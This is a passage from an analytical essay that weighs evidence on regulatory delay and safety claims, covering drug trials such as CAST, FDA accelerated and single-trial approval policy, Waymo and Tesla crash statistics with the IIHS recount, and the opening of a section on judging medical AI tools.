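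The length of the delay is also debatable. It was about seven years if counted from the first encouraging trials, but those were much less conclusive than the later ones. In the largest early trial, 102 of 1,533 patients died on practolol and 127 of 1,520 on placebo. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. If the delay is counted from the Norwegian results, the FDA took about seven months. Its critics can fairly reply that the agency had slowed American research through its caution about beta-blockers, some of which had caused tumours in animals.

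Practolol, the drug in Wardell's estimate, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Other beta-blockers were safer, but faster approval of practolol would have injured some Americans.

The delay probably caused thousands of deaths, and perhaps tens of thousands. But to reach 119,000, one has to assume the longest delay and far more prescribing than doctors did once they had good evidence.

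### The CAST trial

In the 1980s American doctors were also giving heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The FDA had approved them for serious rhythm disorders, but many doctors prescribed them to people whose extra heartbeats caused few or no symptoms. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives. When the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this, some doctors refused to enrol their patients because they thought it wrong to give anyone a placebo.

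CAST began by giving each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent went on to the main part of the trial. Researchers then randomly assigned them either to stay on the drug that had worked or to switch to a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which they were taking. The researchers stopped this comparison for encainide and flecainide in April 1989. The final count, after an average of ten months, was:

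| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Doctors misjudged encainide and flecainide because the extra beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, and a drug can suppress them without repairing the damage. The two drugs also slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In scarred muscle, a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. Doctors could see on a heart monitor that the extra beats had gone, but not that the risk of a fatal rhythm had risen.

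Doctors' own experience was misleading too. Patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress tend to have healthier hearts, so those who responded to the drugs would have done relatively well anyway. CAST avoided this problem by comparing responders who took the drugs with responders who took a placebo. Without a placebo group, a doctor with 20 such patients might see one additional death in ten months and could not easily tell that the drug had caused it, because these patients often die of heart rhythm problems anyway.

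Estimates of the total harm deserve the same scrutiny as Lasagna's. In the 1995 book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore put the American death toll from drugs of this kind at about 50,000. At the death rates in CAST, reaching that toll would require treating about a million patients for ten months each, and many patients outside the trial were healthier or sicker than those in it.

Before CAST, doctors could have known that the evidence for encainide and flecainide was weaker than the evidence for beta-blockers. Researchers testing beta-blockers were already counting deaths in the 1970s, while the evidence for the other two drugs was mainly heart recordings.

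### Cancer drugs that the FDA approved early

Since 1992, the FDA's *accelerated approval* program has allowed a drug for a serious disease to go on sale if it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to check that the benefit exists, although the FDA has often been slow to enforce this. Because most of these drugs were later tested further, they provide an unusually good base rate for how often promising surrogate results lead to real benefits.

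Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published one in JAMA in 2024. They examined cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which gave them more than five years of follow-up on 46 approvals, each for one drug in one kind of cancer. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* gives the breakdown:

| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular approval, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
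| Regular approval, with neither shown | 9 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 7 | 15% |

Of the 46 approvals, 43 percent showed a clinical benefit, but the FDA converted 63 percent to regular approval. A company that cites the conversion rate as its odds of success counts as successes nine approvals for which nobody had shown that patients lived longer or better. If all seven unfinished trials succeeded, the share with a clinical benefit would rise to 59 percent. Fourteen of the 46, or 30 percent, showed longer survival, compared with 14 percent of accelerated approvals between 2008 and 2012.

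The other 26 approvals aren't evidence of 26 harmful drugs. Seven were still in trials. The FDA converted nine anyway, based on other evidence such as slower tumour growth. Even a withdrawal doesn't prove harm, since the drug may simply have done no better than the existing treatment. To show that a drug is harmful, researchers have to find that patients who took it did worse than similar patients who didn't, as they did in CAST. Still, a cancer drug that doesn't extend life can leave patients worse off through its side effects, or because they took it instead of something better.

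In these percentages, a drug that adds two weeks of life counts the same as one that adds two years. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues estimated the size of the gains in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (BMJ Medicine, 2025). They studied 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020, looking at patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. For each approval, they applied the survival results from clinical trials to the patients who used the drug during early access, before the FDA converted the approval or the drug was withdrawn.

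About 179,000 patients got early access and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or roughly five months each. Few gained close to that average, because three of the 90 approvals produced 68.4 percent of the gain. Two were for immunotherapies, nivolumab for melanoma and pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and the third was for a lung cancer combination that included pembrolizumab. These three averaged about 17,400 years each, while the other 87 averaged fewer than 300. The typical approval gained practically nothing, since 41 gave patients no extra life in the model and four shortened their lives.

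Naci and colleagues also sorted the approvals by the evidence on survival. Trials showed longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. For the remaining 33, the effect on survival was unknown, often because the trial had no comparison group or hadn't run long enough. Their model counts drugs with no survival data as a gain of zero, which probably understates the total. They also included survival differences that were too small to be statistically significant, so some of the four losses may be due to chance.

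These findings give people who want faster approval a strong argument. By this estimate, Medicare patients would have lost about 76,000 years of life if the FDA had made them wait for confirmatory trials of all 90 uses, and younger patients would have lost more. Unlike the forecasts about driverless cars, this estimate is based on trials of drugs that patients actually took.

People who worry about premature trust can point out that 48 percent of the patients took a drug for a use in which trials showed no survival benefit, and that the model leaves out nonfatal side effects. In 2020, nearly twice as many patients took drugs with no survival benefit as took drugs with one. Medicare also spent an extra $20.1 billion because of early access, only a third of it on uses with a shown survival benefit.

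Because a few drugs produced most of the gain, citing the average is a mistake when arguing for a particular drug. A new drug approved on similar evidence, as Replimune has sought for its melanoma treatment, has perhaps a 30 percent chance of extending life and a much smaller chance of doing as much good as nivolumab. For the same reason, a regulator can't dismiss delay as harmless just because most of the drugs it holds back do little. Delaying one of the 90 approvals at random would have had only a 1 in 30 chance of affecting one of the three big successes, but delaying one of those would have lost more years of life than delaying 50 of the others.

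### One pivotal trial by default

For decades the FDA usually required two *pivotal trials* for a new drug, the main trials meant to show that it works. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that the default would now be one. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) still calls for confirmatory evidence alongside the trial, such as research on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. The FDA could also ask for a second trial if the first had flaws, measured a surrogate, or tested a drug whose mechanism was unclear.

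Prasad and Makary's case is partly about cost, since a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, but they argue that companies were still unsure when the FDA would accept this. They also argue that two badly designed trials are worse than one good one, and that scientists now understand drugs well enough to rely less on repetition.

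They concede that repetition gives strong protection against chance. By their figures, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. Patients, however, need to know how likely it is that a drug that has passed is useless, and this depends on the base rate. Suppose that a trial detects a drug that works 90 percent of the time:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
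|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.7 percent | 0.08 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.7 percent |

Requiring a second trial would also keep some good drugs from patients, since only 81 percent of the drugs that work would pass both. The best balance depends on how bad it is to reject a good drug and how bad it is to approve a useless one. But the table shows that the new default of one trial is risky in fields where few drugs work. If half of the drugs in a field work, few of those that pass one trial will be useless, but if only a tenth work, one in five will be.

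CAST poses a problem for both sides of this dispute. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats so reliably that they would also have passed a second trial that measured the same thing. That supports Prasad and Makary's view that the number of trials matters less than what they measure. But Prasad and Makary also write that biochemical and intermediate changes can "tell a complete biologic story". Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. It went on to cut deaths so sharply that the effect is visible in national statistics. Doctors in the 1980s also believed they had a complete story about extra heartbeats, but it turned out to be wrong.

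A first trial that only just succeeds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if its estimate of the benefit is exactly right, an identical second trial would succeed only about half the time. And with fewer patients taking the drug before approval, researchers are more likely to miss a rare side effect.

Other objections were about how the FDA made the decision. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked what data supported the change and whether anyone else had been involved. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for years, said he left partly because of the policy and how it became public. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific factors in the FDA's article reasonable but thought it was too short to set out a policy.

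Califf also pointed out that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official*, asked, "What is the problem with existing policy that requires change?" The reform won't speed up drugs that needed only one trial under the old policy, so any estimate of the lives it saves should count only drugs that would otherwise have needed a second trial, and only the time that trial would have added. Its likely harm is limited in the same way.

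Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked whether the new default was official policy or only the view of two officials, which would matter once they had left. Makary resigned in May 2026. The following month the FDA issued a revised draft of its formal guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which keeps the single-trial route. In a note to clients, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the draft as making one trial the default.

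The draft is stricter than the journal article. A company with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence, usually from proper trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. The draft also addresses the problem in the table above. If a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, for example because scientists don't understand the disease well, the usual 2.5 percent threshold may let through too many false positives, and the FDA may demand a tougher one. For severe diseases with no good treatment, the FDA may accept more uncertainty, because rejecting or delaying a drug that works would do more harm.

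The guidance is a draft, and even final guidance doesn't bind the FDA. In July the agency also said that several of Makary's other announcements, including some in journal articles, weren't agency policy, according to DeGette's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) for a congressional hearing. DeGette had asked the FDA about these announcements but didn't list them in her statement, so it's unclear whether the single-trial article was among them. The FDA's letter to her wasn't public either, which left companies, investors and patients "in a quandary", according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026).

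Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner when Makary left, has since resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is replacing him. The White House has withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job, and Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. A company planning its trials today can follow the June draft, but the officials who wrote it may well have left before a pivotal trial ends.

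## Checking a company's own record: driverless and driver-assisted cars

CAST exposed two dangerous heart drugs because researchers had assigned patients to a drug or a placebo at random. Nobody assigns journeys at random to a robotaxi or a human driver. Evidence about driverless cars comes from companies' reports of their own crashes, compared with what the police record about everyone else, and small choices in that comparison can change the answer a lot. Six questions catch most of the problems:

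1. Who counted the crashes, and could they leave any out?
2. Who supplied the mileage?
3. Do the human drivers in the comparison use the same roads at the same speeds?
4. How bad does a crash have to be before it counts?
5. Has the software changed since the company drove those miles?
6. Could a fleet no safer than human drivers have got the same result by luck?

Sample size comes last because more miles don't repair a biased count.

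### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's latest figures, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, up to the end of June. The cars drove them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
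|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counted its own crashes, but since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has legally required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo takes its count from those reports and lists the ones it used, so outsiders can check them. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was properly parked, because police data exclude such vehicles too. For serious injuries it relies on police reports, and if it can't get one in time, it marks the crash "unknown". If two such crashes had in fact caused serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95 percent to about 91.

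A reporting duty works only if companies obey it. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which dragged her 20 feet. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, so Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. Its total is at least plausible, since four million miles a week from about 4,000 cars is roughly 140 miles a day each, a reasonable distance for a taxi. Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82 percent reduction where none existed.

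The human baseline is harder to settle. Waymo uses local police data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. These are often dense areas with many crashes, so the weighting can raise the human rate considerably. For injuries, Waymo also adds an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report. The human rate is then 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. It reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent) mainly because San Francisco's human baseline is higher.

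Waymo's cars can also be compared with other taxis. The group Impact NYC claimed that they have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but more crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. Whatever the right figure is, Waymo has no driverless record in New York, so the comparison is between its driving in other cities and that of professional drivers in Manhattan traffic. Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxis would be useful but says the public data needed to make one across a range of outcomes don't exist.

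Of Waymo's three outcomes, the airbag count leaves the least room for judgement, because an airbag either fires or it doesn't. Tow-away counts can mislead, because companies tow a car that can't restart its automated driving, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all the companies and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the gap, because automated cars are usually standing still when someone hits them.

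Waymo's totals also combine results from every version of its software since 2020. Liu, the engineering professor who told Zipper that he lacked the raw data, doubted that it made sense to judge versions 1.0 to 3.0 together. Koopman wanted companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that every major update goes through testing and review.

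Waymo's own releases can be used to estimate its record for April to June alone. In June, Waymo (2026) published totals up to the end of March. Subtracting them from the September totals leaves about 28 injury crashes over some 50 million miles, 83 percent fewer than the roughly 160 expected from the human baseline. That reduction is similar to the earlier record. The estimate assumes that Waymo didn't revise its older counts, and rounding could move it by several crashes either way.

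A company's crash rate can be low overall even when its software has a new fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because the cars had been driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had installed the new software everywhere. Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents don't appear in its crash rates. Daniel Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) describes another recall this June, after cars drove past ramp closures into roadworks.

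Luck can't explain the differences in the table. Even if Waymo's baseline for serious injuries were three times too high, human drivers would have had about 19 such crashes. The chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer is less than 1 in 100,000.

### The Insurance Institute's recount

The independent study that TechSpot reported is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers used the same federal reports as Waymo but decided for themselves which crashes to count.

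Comparing the raw reports with police data would have made the robotaxis look much more dangerous than they were. Until June 2025 the Standing General Order covered almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and roughly half of all crashes go unreported.

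Teoh and colleagues narrowed the reports down in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes a person would probably have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

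The cut from 736 to 159 crashes required judgement. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. They counted any crash in which an airbag fired, and usually excluded crashes in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the crashes on which no two did. They counted the 80 crashes for which they answered "yes" and the 79 for which they answered "maybe".

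Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The rates below are crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
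| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

With a sample this size, the reduction could plausibly be from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is low, while most of the human driving was around Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of 67 percent.

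The Austin result is not enough to draw a conclusion from on its own, because human drivers would have had only about two crashes over the same distance. San Francisco has enough crashes to take seriously, but the comparison is poor because Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Among human drivers, just over half of the police-reported crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 percent around Phoenix, which is consistent with Bay Area police recording fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate, though that figure is based on only five crashes.

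The researchers would have had to misjudge many crashes to get the overall result by mistake. They set aside 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor to report. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, about 139 of those, or 45 percent, would have to have been reportable. Another test counts only crashes where the federal reports mention police involvement. Teoh and colleagues found such a mention for 16 percent of the crashes they coded as "no", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 68 percent of those coded "yes". If those percentages hold for Waymo, about 83 of its driverless crashes involved the police, and its rate was still 59 percent below the human one.

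The companies supply the descriptions. Jang ran them through a language model and compared its answers with the separate data fields in the same reports. According to the fields, the automated car hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. It also classified 18 percent of the airbag crashes as too minor to report, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by using the data field, but relied on the descriptions for much else.

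They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, which they took from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo's own researchers. For overstated mileage to account for the 68 percent, Waymo would have had to report more than three times its true mileage. Still, outside researchers can't calculate a crash rate unless the company chooses to share its mileage, and a company with a bad record has little reason to. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location, keep one record per crash, and stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions.

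Waymo said that the IIHS study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses", and it does support their direction. The injury reductions are almost identical, at 81 percent in the IIHS study and 82 percent in Waymo's figures, but the human crash rates used to calculate them are quite different. Human drivers cause 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's figures. The percentages are similar because Waymo counts more injuries for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's own injury rate, which includes minor and alleged injuries, with the lower human rate from IIHS gives a reduction of 55 percent. This comparison is deliberately harsh, and the cities and years don't match exactly, but it gives a reasonable idea of how much the size of the benefit depends on the baseline.

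Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two such crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, a difference that could be chance. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected but too few to show whether cyclists are safer or less safe. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with a baseline of 65.

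### Which objections the study answers

The critics Zipper interviewed in January all spoke before the IIHS study existed. Liu told him he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the cars' safety. The study largely meets that objection for crashes in general, apart from the mileage. It doesn't provide the controlled experiments Liu also wanted, in which researchers would vary the weather and road conditions themselves.

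Liu also thought it unfair to compare Waymo's driving, mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, with all human driving. Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from both sides, which partly addresses this. But 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened where the limit was above 45, compared with about 20 percent of the human ones. The researchers had no data on how many miles human drivers cover at each limit, so they couldn't correct for this. Since slower crashes do less damage, the mismatch matters more when comparing serious injuries than when comparing all crashes.

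Waymo's published reductions don't cover freeways either, because it considers its mileage there too small. It has prepared a baseline for freeways, which *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) sets out.

Liu also worried that robotaxi passengers wouldn't wear seat belts, which would make a crash deadlier. In the IIHS sample, everyone was belted in 28 of the 33 occupied Waymos. That is too few cars to tell whether robotaxi passengers buckle up less often than other people, but most do seem to wear seat belts.

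Koopman's objection that Waymo's cars drive many miles empty is stronger, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. For this reason alone, Koopman expected robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. The IIHS study confirms that occupancy matters. Of the 64 Waymos, 31 were empty, and 81 percent of the crashes with empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55 percent of the others. Teoh and colleagues didn't adjust for empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as its reduction in injuries.

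Jang's figures allow a rough adjustment for empty cars. Across several companies, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of all driverless crashes, but in 44 percent of those with people in the automated car. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its reduction in such crashes would fall from 82 percent to about 72. So empty cars exaggerate the improvement in driving, but they explain only a small part of the reduction. Having nobody inside to injure also reduces casualties, as long as the empty trips don't add much traffic.

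Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that nobody outside Waymo knows how much its remote staff help the cars through confusing situations. She suspected that remote staff were a factor when many Waymos stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German safety company, which concluded that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry best practice. But an audit of procedures can't show how often the cars would have crashed without help.

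The IIHS study doesn't settle this objection, because the federal reports don't distinguish between staff advising a car and driving it remotely. The objection doesn't undermine the measured crash rate, which reflects the cars and staff together, but it matters for forecasts. A company could add cars faster than it adds trained staff, and the old rate might then not hold.

### What two fatal crashes can show

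Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most alarming calculation in Zipper's article. By then Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, one of them a seven-car collision in San Francisco. Waymo was not directly responsible for either, but that is one fatal crash every 64 million miles, compared with one death about every 80 million miles for Americans as a whole.

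Two fatal crashes are too few to give a precise rate. Two in 127 million miles is 1.6 per 100 million, but the 95 percent range runs from 0.2 to 5.7. If the true rate were 0.2, a fleet would have only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more fatal crashes over that distance, and at 5.7 it would have the same chance of two or fewer. The human average of about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles falls inside the range, so Waymo's cars could have been several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Raifman agreed that the mileage was too low for a clear conclusion.

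His comparison also mixes two units. It counts a crash against Waymo whenever one of its cars was involved, even if somebody else caused it, while the national average counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. A consistent comparison would count every human-driven vehicle in a fatal crash. The IIHS study's data include 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

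The same study can't settle the matter, because it recorded no fatal crashes for any company's automated cars. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none.

Waymo's more recent September figures list three crashes with serious injury or worse, a category that includes deaths. Unless a police report is missing, its cars therefore had two or three fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Human drivers would have had about six over that distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15 percent chance of three or fewer.

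In August a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas isn't one of the five areas, and the crash came after the June cut-off, so counting it means also counting later miles. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 320 million miles by the end of September. Three fatal crashes over that distance would give a range of 0.2 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which still includes the human rate. If there were other fatal crashes, the range would be higher.

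### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, is the RAND study that concluded proof might take hundreds of billions of miles. It begins with the easiest test, in which the cars never kill anyone. The calculation works like the earlier one that gave 225 million miles, but it uses a lower death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance rises to 275 million miles.

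Real fleets do have fatal crashes, so the test has to determine whether a lower death rate could be due to luck. The distance needed depends mostly on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving a 20 percent improvement. By the same method, it would need more than 200 billion miles to have the same chance of proving a 5 percent improvement.

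But Waymo claims a far larger improvement than 20 percent, and a large one is much easier to prove. With the human rate of 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, the distances for at least an 80 percent chance of success are roughly:

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 290 million |
| 50 percent | 900 million |
| 20 percent | more than 6 billion |

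This largely explains why experts give such different numbers. Koopman's latest estimate, 2 billion miles, would be enough to detect a 50 percent reduction in fatal crashes but not a 20 percent reduction. If Waymo's cars prevent four in five fatal crashes, the evidence could arrive quite soon. With three fatal crashes on record, Waymo would need about 350 million miles to pass the usual 5 percent significance test, and a fourth crash would raise this to about 415 million. Waymo should fix the date of the test in advance, because checking every quarter and announcing the first success would make it more likely to pass by chance.

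Until then, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since both usually come from violent crashes. Serious injuries are a much better surrogate for deaths than insurance claims are. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo designed and ran those simulations itself.

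### Tesla's two kinds of record

Tesla sells cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise, and also runs robotaxis. People often cite the safety record of the driver-assisted cars as evidence about the robotaxis.

Tesla has for years published crash rates for its driver-assisted cars. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, and gave the national average as one every 702,000 miles. That would make Autopilot about nine times safer, but the comparison fails the third question. People use Autopilot largely on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the national average covers every kind of road and much older cars.

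Comparing crash rates on similar roads wouldn't be enough either, because the driver is supposed to be watching. When a driver grabs the wheel and avoids a collision, Tesla's crash rate improves even though the software failed. To estimate how the car would do alone, an outsider would need to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they hadn't, and Tesla's crash rates include neither.

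The opposite error is possible too. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. An assisted car could therefore be more dangerous than either its software or its driver alone. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which needs constant supervision despite its name. One inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility, and another covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations and several crashes. The videos and inquiries are evidence of particular faults, but they don't give a crash rate without mileage figures.

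The federal reports contain more crashes for Tesla's assistance systems than for any other company's. This doesn't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because Tesla has by far the most cars with these systems on the road, as *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, six months after the IIHS data end. There is no regular account of how far its cars drive unsupervised in each city each month. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Suppose a company has five crashes that drivers would normally report. The crash reports alone can't show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The rate would be about two and a half times the human rate if the cars covered half a million miles, but a quarter of it if they covered five million.

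Waymo's record can't fill this gap because its cars use lidar (laser sensors) and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Each company also chooses its own streets, staffing and standards for release.

Even similar companies can have quite different crash records. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, but 35 percent of its crashes were serious enough that a driver might have reported them, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage, so nobody can say whether it crashed more often. Jang's method doesn't require mileage, and its results suggest that automated cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. But that finding is very uncertain when the largest operator is excluded, because so little data remains, and it concerns the mix of crashes rather than how many there are.

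### A verdict for each claim

| Company and outcome | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crashes on city streets | Well supported | Independent count, 68% fewer; the mileage is Waymo's |
| Waymo, injuries on city streets | Well supported, size uncertain | Reductions from 55% to 82%, depending on the baseline |
| Waymo, serious injuries | Probable | 3 crashes against 58 expected, but Waymo did the analysis |
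| Waymo, deaths | Plausible but unproven | Two or three fatal crashes against about six expected |
| Waymo, freeways and snow | Unproven | No published comparison |
| Tesla, supervised driving | Unproven | Roads don't match, and a person can step in |
| Tesla and Zoox, robotaxis | Unknown | Too little published mileage for a rate |

These grades limit the values a campaigner can use in the formula for deaths from delay. For Waymo on city streets, f for injuries is probably between a half and four-fifths, while f for deaths has to be a forecast, with a range that includes no benefit. For Tesla's robotaxis, there is no measured value of f yet.

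## Checking claims for AI systems already in use

A crash count measures harm directly, so the hard part of judging Waymo was finding a fair human comparison. Most medical AI affects patients indirectly, by giving a score, a warning or advice to someone who may or may not do something useful with it. Developers usually report how often the output is correct, but a correct output may not help the patient.

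### From a correct answer to a life saved

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool worked as intended. A four-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool, which reads clinicians' notes, prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medication.

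To help the boy, four things had to happen:

1. The model had to be right about this patient.
2. Njeri had to make a different decision because of it.
3. The boy had to get treatment that he would otherwise have missed or received later.
4. The treatment had to improve his health.

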